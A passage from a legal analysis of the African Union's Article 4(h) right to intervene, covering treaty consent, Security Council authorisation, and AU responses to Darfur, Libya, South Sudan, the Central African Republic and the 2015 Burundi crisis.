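The clearest text in favour of requiring a fresh request comes from the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers founded in 1873 whose resolutions are influential but not binding. Under Article 4(3) of its resolution *Military assistance on request* (2011), adopted at a session in Rhodes, even if the assistance is based on a treaty, "an ad hoc request is required for the specific ...". Under Article 5, the requesting state may withdraw its consent at any time, "irrespective of the expression of consent through a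 treaty". If these rules governed Article 4(h) of the Act, the Assembly could not rely on a government's ratification to act against its will.

They do not govern it directly, for several reasons:

- The resolution concerns troops that one state sends to another, not troops that an organisation sends under a decision of its members.
- It covers riots, sporadic violence and terrorism, below the level of a civil war.
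- The purpose of the assistance must be to help the requesting state against rebels or other non-state groups.

Article 4(h) is mainly for the opposite situation, in which the government is the problem. Its defenders can also point to Article 3 of the resolution, which prohibits military assistance meant to support a government against its own population. The lawyers at Rhodes were worried about foreign armies keeping rulers in power, whereas an Article 4(h) intervention would act against the ruler.

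Even so, the resolution is awkward for advance consent. If an operation to help a government with a minor disturbance needs a new request despite a treaty, it is odd to require less for an invasion. One can reply that requiring a new request makes sense for a treaty of mutual help, where the government can be expected to ask, but defeats the purpose of a clause meant for governments that refuse. The Rhodes rule would then leave Article 4(h) without effect, but it does not follow that states are free to write a clause that overrides the rule.

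Specialists still have not agreed on the answer. The International Law Association's committee, whose members include Lieblich and Erika de Wet, took up the subject in 2018, partly because the Rhodes text was narrow in scope. The committee's outline lists treaty-based consent, ad hoc consent and withdrawal as topics it has yet to work through, and the Association extended the committee's mandate to 2026 so it could finish.

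### What a ratifying state agreed to

Even if a state can consent to force by treaty, the members of the Union may not have done so when they ratified the Act. Those who argue that they did point out that no state entered a reservation, a formal statement excluding part of a treaty, to Article 4(h) or any other part of the Act. The clause also specifies who may intervene, who decides, and which crimes justify intervention.

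The absence of reservations is weak evidence that governments were enthusiastic, but a ratification is legally valid even if the government was unenthusiastic or did not read the treaty closely.

A better argument for the critics is that the clause is vague. The Rhodes resolution requires a "specific" request and defines a request as agreement to the "terms and modalities" of the assistance. Under one heading in the International Law Association's outline, consent must be "clear and certain". Dyani-Mhango, who supports the right, wrote in 2012 that no AU treaty, decision or resolution defined intervention, and listed this among the obstacles the Union should resolve before trying to use the power. A state that agreed to "intervention" in 2001 might have meant a few battalions guarding refugee camps or an army marching on its capital.

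One reply is that a state can consent to a procedure without knowing the outcome, as it does when it accepts a court's jurisdiction over future disputes. The Charter is hardly more exact, since it does not define a "threat to the peace", yet nobody argues that it is too vague to bind its members. Fogwell's summary suggests a second reply, that the Assembly's mandate would supply the missing terms.

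The analogy with the UN Charter holds up to a point, but Article 42 of the Charter mentions specific means, such as blockades and operations by air, sea or land, while Article 4(h) uses only the word "intervene". If the mandate supplies the terms, the target state's consent in 2001 covers whatever 37 other governments later write, which is a lot to infer from a single line.

The vagueness of Article 4(h) probably limits a state's consent instead of cancelling it. A cautious lawyer would read unclear consent narrowly, in light of the crimes the clause names. On that reading, troops protecting a besieged town from massacre would have a strong claim to be covered, but troops who stayed for six years to run the country would not. An operation to remove the president would fall somewhere in between, depending on whether he was directing the killing.

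Olivier Corten and Vaios Koutroulis doubt that Article 4(h) means as much as its admirers claim. It may never have been meant as consent to otherwise unlawful force. On one such reading, the clause divides powers within the Union. When force is lawful on some other ground, such as a Security Council mandate, the Union may use it but individual members may not, and the Assembly decides. This reading fits the clause's place in a list of principles by which the Union "shall function". It also fits Article 3(e), under which the Union encourages cooperation "taking due account of the Charter of the United Nations".

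The drafting history counts against this reading, though not decisively. Kioko recalled that the drafters brusquely dismissed the question about the Security Council, which suggests that they wanted a right to act without the Council. In a passage that Amvane quotes, Tiyanjana Maluwa wrote that the debates did not address the consequences for Article 53.

Many writers also describe Article 4(h) as an African version of the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that outsiders may have to act when a state fails to protect its people. Svicevic argues that this description is incompatible with the consent argument, because action under the doctrine is by definition coercive and overrides a state's refusal, whereas the consent argument requires that the state has agreed. Kuwali calls the clause enforcement by consent, then says in the same paper that it allows force "with or without the consent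 of the target state". The two ideas are consistent only if the state is treated as separate from its government, so that the state's agreement in 2001 still counts when the current government refuses.

### Taking consent back

That separation leads to the hardest objection, which is that the government can withdraw the consent while the troops are on their way. A state needs no formalities to do this, as the Congo judgment showed. According to Fogwell, the OAU had faced the problem earlier in Chad, where it sent a neutral peacekeeping force in 1981. The president wanted the force to fight the rebels alongside his army, and when it would not, he withdrew his consent and the mission ended.

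The Chadian and Congolese presidents, however, were revoking permission for particular operations. In the Congo case, Uganda relied on a border security protocol that the two countries had signed in April 1998. The judges found that Congo's permission for the troops predated the protocol and did not derive from it, and that Congo could "thus" withdraw it at any time. They did not have to decide whether a state can also do so when a treaty is the source of its consent.

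Defenders of Article 4(h) can argue that ratification still binds a new government, which may leave the Union but cannot cancel its predecessors' consent by issuing a press statement. They can add that lawyers usually prefer to read a treaty so that each clause has some effect.

But wanting the clause to be effective does not create a power that does not exist under general law. Svicevic accepts that governments are ordinarily bound by their predecessors' treaties, and that the freedom to withdraw consent to force is an exception. The exception exists because holding a state to this consent means fighting its army on its own soil, while breaking other treaty promises leads to protests, compensation or sanctions.

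Erika de Wet, in a 2020 book that Svicevic summarises, takes a position between the two. She accepts that states can consent in advance but thinks they should also give ad hoc consent. This second consent would confirm that a new government had not withdrawn the first, even tacitly, and it would apply to the actual operation. Svicevic replies that a government committing war crimes would refuse to give it, leaving the Union dependent on the Security Council, as the OAU had been. He adds that in the Burundi crisis of 2015 the Union cited Article 4(h) but also asked for the government's consent and the Council's authorisation. This suggests that the Union was not confident that ratification was enough.

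The American lawyer David Wippman subtitled his 1995 article on intervention by treaty "Who Can Say No?", a fair question to ask about a government that is killing its citizens. The International Law Association's committee plans to consider whether a government implicated in genocide can validly request military help. If it cannot, one might argue that it also cannot validly revoke an earlier government's consent to intervention. This argument is attractive because it would keep the clause effective without making treaty consent irrevocable in general. But someone would have to decide that the government is guilty before it could lose the power to revoke consent. Under Article 4(h), the Assembly would make that decision while also being the body that wants to send troops.

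No court has ruled on whether ratification counts as consent. Under existing law, a government that objects to intervention has the better case, because the general freedom to withdraw consent to foreign troops is well established and the exception for treaties is an argument from silence. The case for advance consent is much stronger when nobody with authority objects because the government has collapsed, is divided, or is under attack by rebels and cannot communicate. De Wet's version would still be hard to satisfy in such a case, but it would not be hard to satisfy a rule that consent lasts until someone withdraws it.

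### Articles 53 and 103 of the Charter

Even if ratification is binding consent, Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement action by regional organisations. Supporters of the full argument try to show that this requirement does not apply to Article 4(h) operations. In a 1962 advisory opinion on UN expenses, the International Court of Justice distinguished enforcement action, which is coercive, from peacekeeping. Supporters reason that an operation with the target state's consent is not coercive and so is not enforcement action. Svicevic sets out this reasoning and thinks it follows if one accepts that ratification is consent. He cites a 1996 article in which Wippman argued that consent has the same force whether the intervening states act alone, together, or through a regional organisation.

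The argument is weakest on whether the intervention is "coercive". Peacekeepers arrive with the agreement of a government that could have refused, but soldiers who fight their way past a national army are using coercion, even if a previous president signed the Act. Amvane therefore classes intervention under Article 4(h) as enforcement action. The operation might still fall outside Article 53 if the state's consent remains valid despite the current president's objection. Otherwise, it is clearly enforcement action.

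Article 103, under which Charter obligations prevail over others, adds little as an objection. It resolves conflicts between obligations, whereas Article 4(h) gives the Union a right that it need not use, so a member state can comply with both treaties by waiting for the Security Council to authorise intervention. Kuwali similarly suggests that Article 4(h) lies outside Articles 53 and 103 because it does not conflict with anyone's Charter obligations, though he adds that it may still require authorisation. He is right to add this, because the Charter rule still applies when there is no conflict. If Article 53 covers the operation, the Union needs authorisation whether or not Article 103 applies.

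Most lawyers who have formally considered the question think the Security Council must authorise an intervention. The Pretoria Principles on Article 4(h), produced by a conference at the University of Pretoria in December 2012, reach the same conclusion. In 2001, the international commission that coined the phrase "responsibility to protect" said that states must in every case seek the Council's authorisation first, and doubted that any proposal to dispense with that requirement could win general agreement.

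In 2018 Christian Wyse proposed a justification for Article 4(h) that does not depend on consent. He argues that it is a form of collective self-defence, which does not need authorisation under Article 53, because mass atrocities in one African state threaten the security of all. Svicevic thinks this feasible, given how far some states have stretched self-defence since 2001, but he notes that the Charter requires an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice has understood as an attack from outside the victim's territory. A government's massacre of its own citizens at home does not meet that requirement.

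Amvane argues that the AU must ask the Security Council first but may act if the Council fails to decide, though not if it expressly refuses. He gives three main reasons for letting the AU act without a decision. First, Article 53 is a procedural rule in the Charter, not a peremptory norm, whereas the ban on force had become general law before 1945. Second, AU members lifted the ban on force as regards themselves when they ratified the Act. Third, UN practice has adapted before when the Council could not act. In 1956 France and Britain, as parties to the Suez crisis, would have vetoed any resolution, so the General Assembly sent the first UN peacekeeping force instead.

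Each of these legal reasons is open to challenge. An ordinary treaty rule still binds the states that accepted it, so showing that Article 53 is not peremptory is not enough. The Suez precedent concerned peacekeepers whom Egypt had agreed to admit. A moral reason underlies the legal ones. Amvane takes it from a question Kofi Annan asked as UN Secretary-General: if a coalition had been ready to defend the Tutsi in 1994 but had no prompt authorisation from the Council, should it have stood aside? Amvane answers no, as most people would. That answer supports a view of what the coalition ought to have done, and perhaps of what the law ought to be, but it does not establish what the law is.

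Tladi also takes a middle position, though he is sometimes listed as an opponent of the clause. He describes two extremes, the view that any intervention without the Council's approval is unlawful and the view that Article 4(h) has created a new exception to the ban on force. He suggests that the Council's endorsement is necessary, but that the Council should be deemed to have given it once the Assembly has authorised the intervention, unless the Council decides otherwise. He admits that the wording of Article 53 seems to require a positive decision, but answers that practice has departed from the text of another provision. The Charter requires the concurring votes of the permanent members, which should turn an abstention into a veto, yet states have long accepted that an abstention does not block a decision.

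Tladi does not claim that the law has developed this far. States would have to consistently accept interventions without express approval, and because the ban on force is peremptory, they would also have to accept the resulting rule as peremptory. He calls it "not at all certain" that this has happened or will. The Council's praise for the West African operations of the 1990s is some evidence of such a practice, but presidents had invited those troops. Tladi's argument also does not depend on ratification. He treats the problem as one of the Council's authority, so he could hold his view even if advance consent had no legal effect.

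Both proposals would reverse the effect of the veto. Under Article 53 as written, one permanent member can block an African intervention by voting against it. Under Amvane's or Tladi's rule, the AU could go ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution against it, and one permanent member could keep the operation lawful by vetoing that resolution. The change would suit the AU, but the permanent members would lose the most from it, which helps explain why they may be slow to accept it.

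### A vote, a refusal and a silent Council

The president in the earlier example was elected long after ratification and has an army that is killing civilians in a rebellious province. The Assembly has voted 40 to 15 to intervene, and the president rejects the vote. We can assume that the killings are plainly crimes against humanity and that the Assembly has limited the mandate to protecting civilians in that province. The AU writes to the Security Council, whose members discuss the letter but adopt nothing.

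| Position | Effect of the president's refusal | Effect of the Council's silence | Is the intervention lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification is enough | None while the state remains a member | None, because Article 53 does not apply | Yes, within the mandate |
| Amvane | None, because the state consented in 2001 | The AU may act | Yes |
| Tladi, in Afronomicslaw | Not the deciding question | Might count as endorsement | Uncertain; it depends on whether states accept such a rule |
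| De Wet, as Svicevic reports her | The required second consent is missing | Leaves the AU without authority | No |
| Ad hoc consent only | Decisive | Leaves the AU without authority | No |
| Strict reading of the Charter | Makes the operation enforcement action | The AU needs an express decision | No |

By the reasoning in Heller's post, the operation would be consensual and therefore no precedent for attacks on states outside the Union. That reasoning does not settle whether Article 53 forbids the operation.

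The positions also differ on whether the target state may defend itself. The president's army has no right of self-defence against a lawful intervention. But an unlawful intervention is an armed attack on his state, whatever he has done in the province, and he may ask other states to help repel it. A government with a strong ally would therefore have good reason to announce its refusal early and in writing.

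If either fact were different, the answers would change. A Security Council resolution authorising the force would make it lawful on every view in the table, and one forbidding it would make it unlawful in Amvane's and Tladi's views too. If the president had fled and nobody could speak for the state, there would be no refusal to weigh, and the 2001 ratification would be the state's most recent statement on intervention. Lawyers who accept that a state can consent in advance would then have only Article 53 left to dispute.

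## Darfur, Libya and other crises before Burundi, 2003–2015

When the PSC began work in March 2004, one member state, Sudan, was already committing crimes of the kind that Article 4(h) names. Two rebel movements had taken up arms in early 2003 in Darfur, a region of western Sudan about the size of France. The government responded by launching air raids and arming militias known as the Janjaweed, who burned villages, killed and raped their inhabitants, and drove some two million people from their homes. The United Nations later estimated that 300,000 people had died, most of them from hunger and disease.

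### Darfur and the question of genocide

On 4 July 2004 ministers from the PSC's member states called the situation in Darfur grave but said it "cannot be defined as a genocide". They welcomed the Sudanese government's steps to protect civilians and its promise to disarm the Janjaweed. Adekanye (2004), in *Letter dated 12 July 2004 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, forwarded their decision to the Security Council on behalf of Nigeria, which then chaired the Union. The Assembly, meeting in Addis Ababa from 6 to 8 July, adopted almost the same wording. An online archive misfiles the Assembly's text as the African Union's *Decision on the Hosting of the Football World Cup 2010* (2004).

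The finding that the violence in Darfur was not genocide was defensible. An EU mission there reached the same view that summer, according to Deutsche Welle's *No Genocide in Sudan, EU Says*. Both houses of the US Congress disagreed, and in September Secretary of State Colin Powell also called the violence genocide. Sam Ibok, who ran the AU Commission's peace and security work, asked Washington for its evidence and said that AU observers had found graves holding around eight bodies each, according to the Sudan Tribune's *African Union asks USA to provide evidence of genocide in Darfur* (2004). A UN commission of inquiry reported in January 2005 that it had found no government policy of genocide, but it left open whether individuals had acted with genocidal intent.

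But Article 4(h) also covers war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the same UN commission found Sudan's government and the Janjaweed responsible for both. In July 2004 the ministers and heads of state had condemned attacks on civilians without calling them either. They had also made their decision before the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Union's own human rights body, had finished investigating. Its fact-finding mission ran from 8 to 18 July, starting on the day the summit ended. *Stopping mass atrocities in Africa and the Pretoria Principles* (Perez-Leon-Acevedo, 2016) cites the mission as blaming mainly state forces for mass atrocities in Darfur.

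### A force that Sudan accepted

The Union's soldiers went to Darfur by agreement. On 8 April 2004 Sudan's government and both rebel movements signed a ceasefire, and on 28 May they agreed that the Union would send observers to monitor it, with a small force to protect them. In July the Assembly asked for at least 80 observers and for the protection force to be sent immediately. It also welcomed the commitment of Sudan's government, whose conduct the observers were there to monitor, "to provide overall protection to the Mission".

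It was disputed whether the soldiers could protect anyone else. According to the African Union's *Communiqué of the Thirteenth Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* (2004), the heads of state had understood that the force would protect civilians "within the capacity of the Force". The International Crisis Group's *Help the African Union protect Darfur's people* reported that Khartoum was resisting such a mandate. The force then had 308 soldiers, from Rwanda and Nigeria.

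On 20 October the PSC expanded the African Union Mission in Sudan (AMIS) to 3,320 people, including 2,341 military personnel and up to 815 police. They could protect civilians they found under imminent threat nearby, as far as their resources allowed, but the Sudanese government kept general responsibility for civilians. Khartoum welcomed the new mandate the next day (United Nations 2004). The UN Secretary-General called for the force to deploy quickly, and his spokesman warned in a United Nations statement that it needed "complex and massive planning and logistical support". The PSC later more than doubled the mission's size, and a joint UN–AU force, UNAMID, replaced it at the end of 2007.

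The Assembly had given its reasons in the July decision. It regarded a political settlement as central, wanted the Union to keep leading the response, and treated Sudan's government as cooperative. In *African Union rejects accusations of inaction on Darfur* (Hagos, 2004), Ibok had said that the Union had worked from the start to contain the crisis "without 'sensationalising'" its efforts.

The Union's view of Sudan's cooperation should have changed as the killing went on. Sudan also sat on the PSC and, according to Perez-Leon-Acevedo, used its seat to block deliberations on Darfur, although the PSC's rules exclude a member from discussing its own case. In 2009 a Union panel led by Thabo Mbeki, the former South African president, accepted that war crimes and crimes against humanity had taken place. In July that year the Assembly urged members not to help the International Criminal Court arrest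 Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The Union thus opposed the main attempt at criminal justice while still ruling out force.

### Libya, 2011

In mid-February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, whose security forces fired on protesters. The PSC met on 23 February and condemned the use of lethal weapons against peaceful demonstrators "in violation of human rights and International Humanitarian Law". Serious violations of humanitarian law are war crimes, so this language came close to the grounds for intervention in Article 4(h), although the PSC did not name war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity.

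The PSC next made a decision on Libya on 10 March, at a meeting attended by some of its members' presidents. By then the protests had become a civil war. The African Union's *Communiqué of the 265th meeting* (2011) records that the PSC condemned indiscriminate force "whoever it comes from" and deplored that the demonstrations had turned into an armed rebellion. The PSC also rejected "any foreign military intervention, whatever its form", citing the need to respect Libya's unity and territory, and took note of the government's stated commitment to reform. It did not mention Article 4(h), and it is unclear whether it would have counted an African force as foreign.

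In place of intervention they adopted a plan, which the Union called its roadmap:

- an immediate end to the fighting
- help from the Libyan authorities in delivering humanitarian aid
- protection for foreigners, including African migrant workers
- political reforms to remove the causes of the crisis

The presidents of Mauritania, Congo, Mali, South Africa and Uganda were to take the plan to both sides. On 17 March the Security Council passed resolution 1973, which authorised force to protect civilians and imposed a no-fly zone. The African Union's *Report of the Chairperson of the Commission* (2011) records that the mediators first met in Mauritania on 19 March and meant to fly to Libya the next day, but the resolution now required clearance for the flight, which they did not get. Western and Arab states began air strikes on 19 March. NATO took command at the end of the month and continued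 the campaign until after rebels had killed Gaddafi in October.

Libyan officials told the committee on 25 March that they accepted the roadmap unconditionally. The rebels' National Transitional Council did not attend that meeting. The mediators finally reached Tripoli on 10 April and the rebel capital, Benghazi, the next day, but the rebels rejected the plan because it did not require Gaddafi to step down. A ceasefire that left him in office clearly suited Gaddafi, whose army was stronger on the ground than the rebels' forces. The Assembly adopted more detailed proposals in Malabo in early July, but these were no more successful.

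African governments were divided over the use of force. Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa, the three African members of the Security Council, voted for resolution 1973 a week after the PSC had rejected foreign intervention. South Africa did so even though its president, Jacob Zuma, was one of the five mediators. On 25 March the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Union's own court, ordered Libya to refrain from acts that would cause loss of life, but the Union did not enforce the order.

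### The Central African Republic and South Sudan

In March 2013 the Séléka, an alliance of mostly Muslim rebels, overthrew François Bozizé, president of the Central African Republic. The Union suspended the country the next day. Séléka fighters killed and looted, and mostly Christian or animist militias known as anti-balaka began to kill Muslims in revenge. A UN inquiry later found that both sides had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, but did not find the intent needed for genocide.

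In July 2013 the PSC approved a mission of about 3,600 people, known as MISCA. The Central African Republic's transitional authorities agreed to it, so the PSC did not have to override them. That December the Security Council authorised MISCA and the French soldiers already in the country to use force, and the PSC then raised the mission's limit to 6,000. MISCA probably saved many lives, but it also showed a danger of relying on troops from neighbouring countries. Chad withdrew its contingent in April 2014 after the United Nations accused Chadian soldiers of killing about 30 civilians in Bangui, the capital. A UN force took over that September.

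South Sudan's war began in December 2013, when soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir fought supporters of his former deputy, Riek Machar, and then killed civilians from Machar's Nuer people in Juba. Machar's forces carried out massacres in other towns. Within weeks the PSC asked for a commission of inquiry, the first the Union had set up. Its chairman was Olusegun Obasanjo, who as Nigeria's president had chaired the Union when it made its 2004 decisions on Darfur.

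Obasanjo's commission found that both sides had committed war crimes. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that they had committed crimes against humanity, but not genocide. The commission finished its report by the end of 2014, but in January 2015 the PSC postponed considering it for fear of upsetting peace talks. The Union published the report that October, two months after the parties signed a peace agreement, and supported a special court for the crimes instead of military action.

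Of all these crises, South Sudan gave the Union the best evidence for using Article 4(h), because the Union's own investigators had confirmed two of the three crimes. The PSC could have recommended intervention to the Assembly on that evidence but did not. It is hard to see what an African force would have been ordered to do, since a UN mission with several thousand peacekeepers was already sheltering civilians in its bases, and Ugandan troops had come to support Kiir at his request.

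### The legal basis of the AU's missions

A government or the parties to a peace agreement had accepted the troops in every one of the Union's military missions, although reference lists often include these missions as uses of Article 4(h).

| Mission | Who agreed to it | Role of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi (AMIB), 2003–04 | The government and rebel groups, through ceasefire agreements of 2002 | Replaced it with a UN force |
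| Darfur (AMIS), 2004–07 | The government and two rebel movements, in May 2004 | Endorsed it |
| Darfur (UNAMID), 2007–20 | The government, after it had refused a purely UN force | Created it with the Union and authorised force to protect civilians |
| Somalia (AMISOM and its successors), since 2007 | The government | Authorised it to use force |
| Comoros, 2008 | The president, who requested it | None |
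| Force against the Lord's Resistance Army, from 2011 | The four countries where the rebels operated | Gave political support |
| Mali (AFISMA), 2013 | The transitional authorities, who requested help | Authorised it to use force |
| Central African Republic (MISCA), 2013–14 | The transitional authorities | Authorised it to use force |

The mission in Burundi began before the PSC existed. By May 2004 the PSC wanted to hand it over, and the African Union's *Communiqué of the Peace and Security Council* (2004) records that the PSC extended the mandate by no more than two months and urged the United Nations to take over. In Somalia, the government that consented controlled little of its territory when the troops arrived. This might have made its consent doubtful, but the Security Council's authorisation made the doubt unimportant.

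Perez-Leon-Acevedo places AMIS under Article 4(j), which covers requests by member states, but in July 2004 the PSC cited the agreement of 28 May, not Article 4(j), as the basis for the protection force. Sudan had consented either way, so the difference matters little for the claim about Article 4(h). Kabau (2012), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Role of Regional Organizations*, finds that the Union resolved some crises where negotiation or troops sent by consent were enough, but failed in others. In Darfur, troops sent by consent were not enough.

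### The Pretoria Principles

Nobody had set out in detail when the Assembly should use Article 4(h) until December 2012, when academics, policymakers and practitioners met at the University of Pretoria. They wrote the *Pretoria Principles on ending mass atrocities pursuant to Article 4(h)* (Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, 2012), which contает 31 principles that bind no state. Under the principles, military force is a last resort, for cases in which a state is unable or unwilling to protect its people and peaceful means have failed. The African human rights commission would supply evidence to the Assembly and the PSC, and the Panel of the Wise, a small group of senior figures who advise the Union on conflicts, would give an impartial opinion.

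Under Principle 10, the Union should put saving lives ahead of a "technical or overly legalistic ascertainment" of the three crimes. If the Assembly had followed that advice in 2004, it would have spent less effort on whether to call the killing in Darfur genocide. But the advice also lowers the standard of proof for sending an army into a country. A group of governments hostile to a weak neighbour could exploit the lower standard, despite the drafters' insistence that intervention must not be a "political tool".

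The drafters were less clear about the Security Council. Principle 11 makes the Council's authorisation a legal requirement, but adds that Article 4(h) gives the Union "greater space" to act if the Council is "unwilling or indecisive". They did not explain whether acting without authorisation in that case would be lawful.

Perez-Leon-Acevedo draws on the Principles for a test with five conditions, all of which must hold:

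1. One of the three crimes is taking place or about to.
2. The target state is unwilling or unable to stop it.
3. Measures short of force have failed.
4. The Assembly decides to intervene.
5. The Union seeks authorisation from the Security Council.

He concludes that Darfur and Libya met the test, that the Union should have intervened in both, and that in 2016 it still should.

### Could the Union have intervened?

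He makes a good case that the crimes occurred and that the two states failed to stop them. For Sudan he cites the UN commission, which called the government's response "grossly inadequate and ineffective", and later UN reports that found continuing impunity. In Libya, UN investigators found that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity in 2011 and that his opponents had too. But the conditions concerning the Assembly and the Security Council are decisions that governments have to take, and the Assembly never decided to intervene. At most he shows that it should have, and that depends on whether the Union had a workable operation to vote for.

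In Darfur, whether force was a last resort depends on the date. In July 2004 the ceasefire was three months old and the first observers were still arriving, so it was reasonable to wait. By 2006 the ceasefire had failed, and several thousand African soldiers could not stop attacks on civilians. The best evidence for Perez-Leon-Acevedo's view is the record of AMIS and UNAMID, both of which depended on the permission of a government whose forces were attacking civilians. Although the Security Council had authorized UNAMID to use force, Sudan kept it out of areas where fighting was under way.

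A hostile operation, however, would have needed far more than the Union had. Sudan had an army of roughly 100,000 and an air force, while the African Standby Force existed only as a plan. Even with Sudan's permission, the Union could not deploy 3,320 people without outside help to move and supply them. War with Khartoum would also have endangered the January 2005 agreement that ended Sudan's separate north–south war. It would have threatened the aid that displaced people depended on, since much of it came through government territory. Perez-Leon-Acevedo acknowledges Sudan's resistance, the missing standby force and the PSC's inexperience. He expects Security Council authorisation to bring the outside help that the Union lacked, but authorisation does not oblige any state to send troops, and the United States and Britain were already fighting in Iraq.

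Security Council authorisation was uncertain. According to Human Rights Watch, China, Russia and Pakistan pressed for a milder resolution in July 2004. China and Russia had interests in Sudan's oil, but China justified its position partly as deference to the Union. Its representative said the Council should "listen attentively to the voice of the African Union", according to the United Nations record of the meeting. China's ambassador also said he would defer to the Union on sending the case to the International Criminal Court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Says Darfur Violence Is Not Genocide*. If the Assembly had asked for force, China could no longer have used that argument, though it might have found another.

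The Union also had options between sending observers and invading. The Assembly could have found, without sending troops, that crimes against humanity were taking place. The PSC could have recommended intervention unless Sudan disarmed the Janjaweed by a set date. Khartoum might have doubted the threat and refused, but it would have had to consider that African governments could join Western ones in demanding action. Critics can fairly fault the Union for trying neither option, but they would find it much harder to show that an invasion would have saved more lives than it took.

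Security Council Resolution 1973 allowed states to act in Libya "nationally or through regional organizations", so the Union's members could have joined the operation lawfully without Article 4(h). Perez-Leon-Acevedo reasonably infers that the Security Council would have approved an African request too. Time was a bigger obstacle than the Council. Gaddafi's troops reached the edge of Benghazi on 19 March, and the Assembly did not hold its extraordinary session on Libya until 25 May. Few African air forces could have stopped an armoured column hundreds of miles from their bases at a few days' notice. AU leaders complained that they had lost control of the campaign's aims. An African operation might have kept that control, but only if enough governments had wanted one.

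The argument for intervening in Libya in 2016 is weaker. The country had rival governments and many armed groups, several of them accused of war crimes. Perez-Leon-Acevedo does not specify whom an AU force would have fought, how large it would have been or when it would have left. Intervention there would have been easier to justify under Article 4(h) than an invasion of Sudan, because no government controlled enough of Libya to refuse on behalf of the whole country. But the Security Council had endorsed a Government of National Accord in December 2015, and if that government wanted African troops, it could have asked for them under Article 4(j).

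## Burundi, 2015–2016: the one attempt to use the clause

Burundi, a country of about eleven million people on Rwanda's southern border, is the only member state that the PSC has threatened with force under Article 4(h). At the end of 2015, when it was threatened, Libya, South Sudan and the Central African Republic were all, by many measures, in a worse state. The Assembly had cited the clause once before, in 2006, to support a trial for Chad's former president Hissène Habré, but that decision did not involve troops.

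### The third term and the December killings

Burundi's civil war, fought largely between Hutu and Tutsi armed groups, began in 1993 and lasted more than a decade. The Arusha Accord of 2000, of which the AU is a guarantor, divided power between Hutu and Tutsi and limited presidents to two terms. Pierre Nkurunziza, a former Hutu rebel leader, became president in 2005. Within months his government told the United Nations to withdraw the peacekeepers who had overseen the transition.

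In April 2015 Nkurunziza decided to run for a third term, and protesters took to the streets of Bujumbura, then the capital. The constitutional court ruled that he could stand because voters had not elected him to his first term. The court's vice-president fled the country. Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who chaired the AU Commission, publicly disputed the ruling. In mid-May some army officers attempted a coup. After it failed, Nkurunziza blamed the protesters, and his security forces became more violent. He won the election in July.

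*The African Union and coercive diplomacy* (Wilén and Williams, 2018) describes how the AU first tried its usual tools. It sent envoys, and it declined to observe the election because it did not expect a fair one. It also sent human rights observers, but Burundi delayed them by demanding special visas. In October the PSC announced travel bans and asset freezes, but the Commission never listed the people they would apply to. The plan for a force dates from 14 May, while the coup was still under way, when the PSC asked the Commission to prepare for a possible mission to protect civilians.

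On 11 December gunmen attacked three military posts in Bujumbura. Soldiers and police pursued them into nearby neighbourhoods and, according to several reports, executed young men they suspected of taking part. Even by the government's count, at least 87 people died, more than in any other incident since the civil war. A mission from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was in the country that week and reported extrajudicial executions. When the PSC met, it had the commission's preliminary findings and reports from the AU's own observers, unlike over Darfur in 2004.

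### Ninety-six hours to accept

The PSC met on 17 December at the level of ambassadors. Burundi held the PSC's monthly chair, so the other members had to ask its delegation to leave the room. They then authorised the African Prevention and Protection Mission in Burundi (MAPROBU, its French acronym), with up to 5,000 soldiers, police and civilians for an initial six months. Its tasks were to keep security from deteriorating, protect civilians under imminent threat where it had the means, and help create the conditions for talks between the government and the opposition. It would also help carry out any agreement the two sides reached in those talks, for example by disarming militias.

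Burundi had 96 hours to accept. If it refused, the PSC would recommend that the Assembly authorise intervention under Article 4(h). The AU had never before threatened a sitting government in this way.

The PSC had authorised the mission, but only the Assembly could send it against Burundi's will. If Burundi refused, the PSC would have to meet again and adopt the recommendation, and the Assembly would then have to approve it.

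In its communiqué, the African Union (2015) urged Burundi to confirm its acceptance "pursuant to article 7(3)" of the PSC Protocol, in which members promise to carry out the PSC's decisions. On that reasoning, Burundi had a treaty duty to consent, whereas the argument for Article 4(h) is that a state has already consented by ratifying the Constitutive Act. If Burundi broke a duty to consent, the AU could complain of the breach, but it still would not have Burundi's consent.

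The ambassadors were also acting on a forecast. Solomon Dersso (2016), a legal scholar who published his notes from the summit that followed as *To Intervene or Not to Intervene?*, thinks the drafters erred on the side of caution by treating a risk of grave circumstances as enough to justify preventive intervention. Article 4(h) does not mention prevention, though it would be strange for the clause to require the Union to wait until enough people had died.

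The reaction abroad was warm at first. Crisis Group's *Statement on the AU Authorisation of a Peace Mission to Burundi* (2015), issued the next day, welcomed a "bold decision". The members of the UN Security Council also welcomed the PSC's meeting but gave the mission no mandate.

Burundi's parliament unanimously rejected the force on 21 December, the day the deadline ran out. Two days later the foreign minister wrote to Dlamini-Zuma that deploying it would amount to an invasion, and Nkurunziza said that Burundians would fight any AU troops who came. He may have feared ending up like Laurent Gbagbo, who had refused to leave office in Côte d'Ivoire after losing an election. UN peacekeepers had helped to remove Gbagbo in 2011, and his trial at the International Criminal Court was about to begin.

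The Commission's language softened within days of the refusal:

- On 25 December Dlamini-Zuma announced that she had written to Nkurunziza, urging him to consent.
- On 29 December the Commission offered to discuss the "modalities" of the deployment with his government.
- On 21 January it gave the PSC a concept of operations, the outline plan for the mission, which assumed that Burundi would agree.

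By the time of the summit officials were also considering a smaller force with a weaker mandate, which people in Addis Ababa called "MAPROBU-light".

### The January summit

On 28 January 2016 the AU's foreign ministers held elections for the PSC and gave Burundi another term with 38 votes. Dersso takes this as a first sign that two-thirds of the Union might not consider the situation grave. The vote is consistent with that reading, since the Union then had 54 members and an intervention needed the support of 36. But Burundi and Chad were the only candidates for Central Africa's two seats, so many ministers may simply have accepted the region's choice. Even so, at most 16 governments withheld their votes from a state that the PSC had threatened with force six weeks earlier.

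The next day the PSC met at the level of heads of state, although most presidents had sent ministers or ambassadors. Burundi's delegation made a statement and left, and the other members continued behind closed doors. Dlamini-Zuma opened the closed session by telling them that if Burundi became stable there would be "absolutely no reason" to deploy the force.

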